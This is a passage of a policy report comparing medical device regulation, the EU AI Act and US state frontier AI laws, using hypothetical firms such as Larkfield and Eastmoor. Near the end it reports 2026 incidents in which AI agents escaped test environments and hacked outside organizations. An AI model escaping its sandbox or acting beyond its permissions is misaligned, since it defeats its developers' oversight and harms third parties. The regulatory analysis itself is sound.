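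The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes two sets of tests. Staff first tried replacing some of the usual software documents with a summary of a company appraisal in applications the agency had already reviewed. They then worked with volunteers applying through the De Novo route and compared the normal review, which decided every real case, with a mock application built on the appraisal.

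Reviewers could use either a short statement that the company had passed its appraisal, if nobody expected them to check the basis for it, or a full report. Anything in between left them with more questions than answers, particularly if they had not seen an appraisal themselves. A bank that receives a certificate, a scope statement and a page about the audit has much the same problem.

The appraisals worked better when they drew on operating figures. The FDA collected 250 indicators and metrics, on matters such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad update), and found them more informative than written procedures alone. More mature companies could point to a particular figure that had led them to improve a device, while some could show only that they followed their processes. An auditor of Larkfield could likewise ask when a figure from its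 monitoring last led it to change the model or its filters.

Legal obstacles kept the pilot small. An American agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions, so the pilot had nine participants. Few devices were available because the FDA limited formal use of the new approach to the De Novo route. A De Novo decision on one device also sets conditions for later equivalents, including those from companies the FDA has never appraised. The FDA could not require participants to provide extra information, and it had trouble comparing what they volunteered. It had also chosen not to fix its criteria before the first appraisals, so the results were too vague to support decisions.

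In September 2022, the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing powers. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) mentions an expert who had warned of this early on and felt vindicated. Congress could have fixed the legal problem, but the FDA also found that appraising the company could not replace reviews of each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Such reviews were especially valuable for riskier or novel devices. The FDA could not yet say for which low-risk devices an appraisal would be enough. It thought appraisals could shorten the remaining reviews, since an examiner who has seen how a company tests its code need not ask again for every product.

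The pilot is weak evidence on whether well-run companies make safer devices. The FDA assumed from the start that rigorous processes produce safe and effective software, and with so few devices it had little chance to test that assumption.

### Does one clearance vouch for the next device?

A manufacturer's record might be a better guide than an appraisal of its culture. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of image-reading software from 510(k) review. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, for three of the types a manufacturer would have needed at least one earlier clearance from the same group and would have had to adopt a plan for monitoring its product after sale.

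The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Its reasoning, which Carey quotes at length in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that a clearance shows that one device met the standard, but not that the company would follow the same process for its next device or that the process would suit that device. For example, software that finds a suspicious spot needs different tests from software that scores how suspicious a spot is.

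The agency also reviewed its own files on every device it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided image reading. It had put all the applications on hold at some point, each time partly because of the performance tests or their results, and many came from manufacturers that already had a clearance for such software. A hold is only a demand for better evidence, and some of these devices may have worked well all along. Still, experienced companies kept submitting tests that outside reviewers found deficient, and the exemption would have ended that outside review.

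Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice a change that made the software less safe, but the FDA did not accept this either. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy, so the deployer's staff may be unable to catch the developer's mistake in daily use.

### The silicone that nobody tested

A company that intends to deceive its examiners is harder to catch than one that tests its products poorly. In the French breast implant scandal, the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had checked both the maker and the product, at least on paper. It audited the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) and examined the design file for its implants, which described an approved medical silicone. PIP filled many of the implants with industrial silicone instead, and its founder later admitted to investigators that the company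 had hidden this from the inspectors.

TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued the certifier for 40,000 euros. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

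Her case, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, led to the 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on notified bodies' liability. The court also held that a notified body had no general duty under the directive then in force to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records. It did have to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not comply, but a certifier that makes no unannounced inspections and examines no devices is unlikely to find such evidence.

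The EU's 2017 regulation closed much of this gap. As adopted, it required notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During that visit, they had to test a sample of the devices, or a sample from the production process, against the technical documentation.

PIP's examiners approved a description of a product and never compared it with what patients received. An auditor who tests only a staging copy of an AI model makes the same mistake. The auditor could fix this cheaply by opening an ordinary customer account without telling the developer, running the same tests and comparing the answers. This would not work for internal deployment, where there are no customer accounts, and a dishonest developer might learn to recognize the auditor's traffic.

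### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

A developer's honest tests can also mislead a deployer. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, built a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although it had no FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked it against records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

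| Measure | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| Chance that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without (a coin would score 50 percent) | 63 percent; Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent |
| Stays in which the model raised an alarm | 6,971, or 18 percent |
| Alarms that were right | About 843, or 12 percent |
| Sepsis cases that the model missed | 1,709, or 67 percent |
| Sepsis cases that it caught and doctors had not treated in time | 183, or 7 percent |

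The last row matters most to a hospital, because an alarm is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they turn on the model. That is a reasonable objection to the alarm threshold, which Wong and colleagues set within Epic's recommended range, but the 63 percent figure does not depend on the threshold. In 2022, Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data.

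A later study of the original model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), suggests one reason why Epic's figures looked better. The study again used Michigan records. The model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the study counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 percent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. To a large extent, the model was probably detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

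A weak model can still help in the right setting. In a randomized trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) in a Cleveland emergency department, staff and a pharmacist received the model's warnings for about half of 598 patients. Those patients typically got antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the software. An audit of Epic's development process would not have predicted the poor result in Michigan or the good one in Cleveland, because both depended on the patients and on how each hospital responded.

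### How many hospitals look for themselves?

Much hospital AI never goes through device review. Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools and certain programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that generative AI assistants and hospital-built models also frequently fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The hospital may be the only one that checks these tools.

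In a 2023 survey cited in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, 61 percent of American hospitals that used AI had tested its accuracy locally, and 44 percent had used their own data to check it for bias. These figures may have risen since. They count hospitals that ran some evaluation, but don't measure how good it was or whether hospitals stopped using models that failed.

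Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and the article suggests that few of them have the staff for such work. They may also have too few patients. A small hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and the same rate of sepsis as Michigan would see about 130 cases. If 5 percent of its patients belonged to a minority group, six or seven of those cases would be in that group, far too few to tell whether the model misses them more often. The Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) makes the related complaint that many hospitals repeat such evaluations without sharing what they learn. Pooling the results would help with common faults, but each hospital would still have to check its own way of working.

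The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, has begun to set expectations for deployers. In 2025 it issued guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry. The core recommendations, according to OR Manager (2025), are a multidisciplinary governance committee, validation on local patients and workflows before a model goes live, and continuous monitoring afterward. On June 1, 2026, the Joint Commission announced a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. The certification assesses whether they have the governance, monitoring, education and accountability to use AI safely, according to 2 Minute Medicine.

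This is an organizational assessment of the deployer, and its value will depend on how closely the assessors examine local validation. A committee is easy to set up and document, but a hospital with an excellent AI committee would still have missed the problem that Wong and colleagues found if it had relied on Epic's published figures. Large hospitals that already test their software are presumably the most likely to earn the certificate, while the small ones that need help most may not apply.

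Some academic medical centers both develop and deploy AI, like a frontier company that uses its own model. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, who headed the FDA when the precertification pilot began, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that these centers develop and use, rather than treat it as a commercial device or leave it unregulated. A center that builds its own model knows both the training data and the patients, so it is well placed to find faults, but it has no outside buyer to ask questions.

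### A device has a purpose

Device review depends on the intended use. Norwell's software looks for tumors on chest X-rays, so the FDA can ask how many it finds, how many healthy people it wrongly flags, and whether the test images resemble those of real patients. Michigan could evaluate Epic's model because it had a single use. Larkfield's model writes code, answers questions about viruses and drafts loan recommendations, and its customers will think of more uses. No finite set of tests could show that it is safe and effective for every use.

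Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine other conditions that make this kind of approval workable, drawing mostly on drugs.

| Condition | Drugs and devices | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can define the product | It is a molecule or a particular device | Many firms can modify the model, and it is unclear when it becomes a new one |
| Known tests can measure the harm | Researchers have studied harms such as liver damage for decades | Some harms may be ones that nobody has imagined |
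| The regulator can see the tests | Companies register drug trials, and outside experts help design them | Developers share little, and their documentation is inconsistent |
| Unapproved products are under control | A failed drug mostly sits harmlessly on a shelf | A thief could run a model that its developer never released |

Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and closer oversight could remove some of the obstacles, and that a small number of large developers would be easier to watch than a crowded industry. They also see an advantage in approval, because a company that expects to bring many products to the same regulator has a strong reason to keep its trust. Frontier developers release models far more often than drug companies release drugs, so this incentive might work well on them.

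Frontier developers already test for feared uses, which partly substitutes for testing against an intended use. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons, for example, specify a kind of user and a kind of harm, which makes a test possible. But a model that stays below every threshold is safe only with respect to the listed dangers, whereas a device that works for its intended use does what its buyer wanted.

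The FDA has not yet authorized a device that uses generative AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September, none of which used generative AI. In August the agency published a discussion paper on how it might review such devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the FDA is considering an approach modeled on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behavior, then some form of clinical check, such as running silently alongside doctors or answering people who play patients. The FDA would examine the finished product for its intended use.

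The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Experience with drugs gives some reason for caution. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

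General models enter medical devices as components. One idea in the paper is that a developer such as Larkfield could file confidential information about its model with the FDA, and companies that build devices on the model could refer to the file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The same division would suit Eastmoor's loan assistant, because the assistant has a stated purpose that an examiner can test and the model inside it does not.

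The device company is exposed to changes in a model it does not control. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. Norwell can write a change control plan for its own updates, but to write one for Larkfield's, it needs Larkfield to tell it what is coming or at least keep the old version running long enough for Norwell to test the new one.

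## What does the EU AI Act require of deployers, and what of providers?

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, borrows a good deal from European device law, including technical files, quality management systems and notified bodies. It goes further than device law by also giving legal duties to the organization that uses a product. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, a label that depends on the system's purpose. Some high-risk systems are parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The rest serve sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, border control and judging creditworthiness. General-purpose models have separate rules, which apply to their developers.

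If Eastmoor Bank lends to people in the EU, its loan assistant is high-risk, even if it only prepares a draft for a loan officer. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but never those that profile people. Using personal records to judge who is likely to repay is profiling.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules.

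| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties, through its AI Office |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on providers and deployers of Annex III systems, including the loan assistant |
| August 2, 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

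Systems already in service by the relevant date are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterward, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If Eastmoor starts using its assistant in November 2027, it could run it for years without any of the high-risk duties. The bank would lose the exemption if it redesigned the assistant. It is less clear what happens if Larkfield replaces the underlying model and Eastmoor changes nothing, even though the assistant might then behave quite differently.

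### What a deployer must do

Article 26 contains most of a deployer's duties. Eastmoor must make sure its staff use the assistant according to the provider's instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*) and give them the support they need. A loan officer who needs a manager's signature to overrule the assistant arguably lacks the authority, and one who has 90 seconds for each file probably lacks the support.

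Where the bank controls the assistant's input data, it must keep that data relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as a table by Taylor Wessing notes. It must also monitor the assistant in use. If Eastmoor has reason to think the assistant is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must warn the provider and the authorities and stop using the assistant. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) also lists this duty. After a serious incident, the bank must tell the provider immediately and then the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide their case, and cooperate with any official inquiry.

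Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Eastmoor's officers read every file closely in the first month and none by the sixth, so an inspector who arrived after a year might find no logs from the months when officers were still reading the files. Banks must keep these logs with their other records under financial services law, which may require them to keep the logs longer.

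No certificate exists to show that a deployer has met these legal duties. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help Eastmoor organize the work, but Article 26 doesn't require one, and holding one doesn't replace the duties. Enforcement comes afterward, when an authority investigates and can fine the deployer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. Eastmoor therefore has to do this assessment. A private company that screens job applicants with AI usually does not have to, although hiring is also a high-risk use.

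In this assessment, the bank describes how it will use the assistant, for how long and how often. It identifies the groups of people who could be harmed and the likely harms. It also describes the arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. It then sends the results to the national authority, using a questionnaire that the AI Office has to design. Under the Omnibus, it can refer to parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

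The authority does not have to approve any of this before the bank starts. Eastmoor might correctly identify a risk to applicants with foreign surnames, but Article 27 does not require it to test whether the assistant scores those applicants lower; testing is mainly the provider's job.

### What a provider must do

The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these concern the product. Article 17 also requires the company to have a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reports and records. The procedures must also state which managers and staff are responsible for what.

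The quality management system that the Act requires of providers resembles one under ISO/IEC 42001, except that the company cannot choose the objective, which is to ensure compliance with the Act. A small provider can have simpler procedures than a large one, but the Omnibus keeps the condition that they must be rigorous enough for the AI system to comply. For a loan assistant, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, but it sets no specific error rate. The standards that are still missing should eventually make this requirement more exact.

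Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service. In one of the two main forms, called internal control, the provider does the assessment itself, with no outsider involved. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, registers the system in an EU database.

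The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, which examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The notified body can see the training and test data and ask for more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It also carries out periodic audits. This process comes much closer to assessing both the company and the product. The resulting certificate expires after at most four years for an Annex III system.

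Loan assistants don't need assessment by a notified body. Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need one, and even their providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied the official standards. The Omnibus lists the specialties for which notified bodies can seek designation, and the only Annex III entries are three types of biometric system. For AI in a regulated product, the assessment follows the rules for that product, and the Omnibus now requires it to cover the Article 17 quality management system too.

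A new arrangement applies to high-risk systems that need outside assessment and run on their provider's own general-purpose model. Except in regulated products, the AI Office is responsible for assessing these systems, and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays but apparently no longer chooses its assessor, whereas Poly Implant Prothèse could choose TÜV Rheinland. For now, this can apply to only a few biometric systems.

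A provider that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. American device makers can also plan changes in advance, but the FDA reviews their change control plans first, whereas Eastmoor would approve its own.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

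If Eastmoor bought a finished loan assistant from a software company, it would start with only a deployer's duties. Under Article 25, it would take on the provider's duties too if it put its own name on the product or substantially modified it. A company also becomes a provider if it gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, which is easy to do by accident. For example, a manager who sets up a general office chatbot to rank loan applicants may make the bank the provider of a high-risk system.

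In the running example, Eastmoor counts as a provider even without Article 25 because it built the assistant itself. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The bank is therefore both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, while Larkfield is the provider of the model inside it.

Eastmoor therefore wrote the instructions that Article 26 requires it to follow. If they require an officer to open the applicant's file and record a reason for each refusal, an inspector can check whether officers did so, but if they only tell officers to "review" each draft, almost anything will comply. As the provider, the bank must also design the assistant so that people can oversee it effectively, but before launch only the bank itself judges whether it has done so.

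When another company takes over as provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must help it. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Eastmoor could use it to demand advance notice of changes to Larkfield's model. The Act does not expressly mention such notice, so a bank with little bargaining power may not get it. Since the Omnibus, a supplier or an original provider that fails in these duties risks the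 same maximum fine as a deployer that breaches Article 26.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarizes the Commission's test, under which a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. If Larkfield trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, Eastmoor would become a provider only by using more than 10²⁶ to retrain it, which no bank is likely to do. Even then, its duties as a model provider would cover only the modification.

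Williams and colleagues report that the AI Office expected very few downstream developers to fall under the model rules. The rules therefore exempt thousands of small firms, but also any firm that removes a model's safety training, since this takes far less computation than the limit above which the rules apply.

The Commission, however, treats any further training of the model by its original developer, Larkfield, as part of the same model's life cycle, whether it happens before or after release. Such training never creates a new model, and Larkfield's duties continue. This avoids much of the argument over when a model is new, which Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to escape by regulating companies.

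### Duties for general-purpose models

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models. Larkfield must keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office. It must give companies such as Eastmoor enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers can show that they meet these duties through a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

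| | Duties about the model | Duties about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Document training and tests; inform firms that build on the model; summarize its training data | Have a copyright policy |
| Article 55 | Evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke bad behavior; assess and reduce its systemic risks | Track and report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from attack |
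| Code of Practice, chapter on safety and security | Report on each model; usually have independent outsiders evaluate it | Write a safety framework; assign responsibility for risks; provide staff and money |

Under the Code, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk in its own framework, much as a company sets its own risk limits under ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Office can object, and its objection carries more force than any certifier's could.

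The requirement for outside evaluators is the closest these rules come to an independent check on a model before release. It has exceptions, for instance when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators cannot block a release, and neither their evaluation nor signing the Code gives the developer a certificate. The Omnibus states that codes of this kind have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act.

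The Code covers some of what a frontier company does as its own deployer. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, notes that each model report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. Article 26 is much less useful here. Its duties to assign competent overseers, keep logs and suspend a dangerous system do not apply when Larkfield uses its internal coding agent, because the agent serves none of the purposes in Annex III.

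### The loan assistant, duty by duty

From December 2027, Eastmoor and Larkfield would share the work as follows.

| Duty | Who has it | Who checks before the first loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for systemic risks | Larkfield, as provider of the model | Larkfield, usually with outside evaluators if it has signed the Code |
| Explain the model's limits to the bank | Larkfield, as provider of the model | Eastmoor, if it asks good questions |
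| Test the assistant for accuracy and bias | Eastmoor, as provider of the assistant | Eastmoor |
| Run a quality management system | Eastmoor, as provider of the assistant | Eastmoor |
| Assess the effect on applicants' rights | Eastmoor, as deployer | Eastmoor, which sends the result to the authority |
| Assign and train loan officers to oversee the assistant | Eastmoor, as deployer | Eastmoor |

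The EU AI Act does not require a third party to test an AI assistant before a bank uses it to help decide whether to refuse a loan, or require anyone outside the bank to check that its officers can recognize a bad recommendation.

Banks already have supervisors, and the Act relies on them. If Eastmoor follows the governance rules in financial services law, the Act treats most of its duty to have a quality management system as fulfilled, along with its duty as a deployer to monitor the assistant. As the assistant's provider, it still needs specific procedures for managing AI risk, monitoring the assistant, and reporting serious incidents. Relying on the existing rules saves the bank from running two parallel systems. But a supervisor that has spent years examining credit risk may know little about language models, so how well it can oversee the assistant depends heavily on whether it hires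 people who understand them.

National authorities and the AI Office also divide enforcement. The national financial authority would normally supervise Eastmoor's assistant, and the AI Office supervises Larkfield's model. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own model, and it supervises the developer when the developer deploys those systems. National authorities still supervise other deployers. If the assistant marked down people with foreign surnames because of something in the model's training, the authority that received the complaint might need the AI Office's help to find the cause.

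### Does the Act cover tests inside the company?

The Commission's first big enforcement case may depend on whether the Act covers internal testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked outside organizations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's requests to developers concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

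On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A breach could cost a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation can bring a fine on its own. The Commission could therefore fine a company for obstruction even if the company won the argument over testing.

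The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by Open Future (2025), also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". In an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation. On a strict reading, a model that escapes during a test is not yet a product, regardless of the damage it causes.

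The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pistillo likewise reads Article 55 and the Code as requiring developers to manage a covered model's risks during development, before it reaches the market. The Commission has already taken this view of at least one incident. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required, after models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

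The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that the company later sells. Its developer had to manage the risks all along, and selling the model brings it under the Act. The Act is much harder to apply to a model that the company never releases, and a developer might not decide whether to release a model until after an accident. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape probably does not count as such testing, even if a company is hacked.

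Timing may give the companies another argument. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters) reports that the Commission was already in talks with them about the incidents on July 31. The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later, although the duties had already applied for a year.

Larkfield's engineers used their coding agent for real work for four months, so Larkfield could hardly call all of it testing. The Act covers providers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that the Act can therefore apply to internal use, unless the company developed and used the system solely for scientific research. That argument would help the Commission if some of the engineers worked in the EU. If they all worked in California, the Commission would have to argue that somebody used the agent's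 output in Europe.

Even if the Act applies, it may require little. The agent is not high-risk, and the duties for general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the market. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, would also exempt a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Larkfield could claim that its agent qualifies, but the Commission could reply that the agent writes the software behind the service Larkfield sells. Pistillo regards the Act's coverage of internal deployment as an open question.

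The AI Office's strongest powers are to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but these are also hard to use on an unreleased model, which has no customers to recall it from. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. He suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and thinks regulators might restrict models' internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. A restriction on how the company runs its tests would still apply when it started testing the next model.

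## What will auditors check under the new American rules for frontier AI?

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but three states now have laws on frontier developers, and one will require an outside audit every year. A bill in Congress would add a second, more demanding check and override most of the states' rules. These rules all apply to companies like Larkfield, both as developers and as the first deployers of their own models.

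### Three similar laws, one audit

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to hire anyone to check what it publishes. SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, to publish a report with each new model, and to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar.

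Illinois took the same approach and added an auditor. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, compares the three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
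|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Yearly revenue that makes its developer "large" | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

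The trigger therefore depends on properties of both the model and the company, while most of the duties fall on the company. In Illinois, as in California, the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

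### What the Illinois auditor will look at

From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the law and assess the internal controls it uses to comply. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to hire one. The auditor needs proven competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which would rule out many accounting firms unless they hire experts.

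The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to read the framework and look for evidence that the company followed it. Suppose Larkfield promises to test every new model for hacking ability and to have its safety chief sign off on the results. If it released five models in 2028, the auditor might ask for five sets of results and five signatures, each dated before that model's release. The auditor would also check that Larkfield published a report with each model and told the state about serious incidents on time. LegiScan lists risks from internal use among the matters the framework must cover, so the audit should cover Larkfield's coding agent as well as the service it sells.

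The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so they can fix problems before they have to publish them.

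This is an organizational assessment. The auditor may need to understand model tests to tell whether Larkfield ran them properly, but the law describes the job as checking compliance, and an auditor could probably finish it without prompting the model.

Illinois sets no licensing test for its auditors. In California, AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about their conduct. SB 813, from the same year, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but the original version of the bill offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. That would have given developers a reason to seek a certificate, but also to choose the body that granted one most easily.

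### Two examinations in the FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte of California introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill separates two questions that Illinois either combines or leaves out. A compliance audit would check whether a developer follows its own framework, and a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would assess whether the framework and the way the company is run are good enough.

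| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need it | Those with AI spending of at least $1 billion and revenue above $50 million over three years | Those with AI spending of at least $10 billion and revenue above $5 billion over three years |
| What the examiner decides | Whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework | Whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable |
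| Who examines | Any competent third party, if neither side has a financial interest in the other | An organization that the Commerce Department has licensed |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the government at the same time |

Both apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The spending tests come close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but the bill keeps the computing threshold as well. A company's framework must cover each of its "frontier models", so it could leave out a very capable model trained just below that threshold. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Raising the computing threshold would help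 if ordinary models came to exceed it, but it wouldn't bring in dangerous models trained with less computing.

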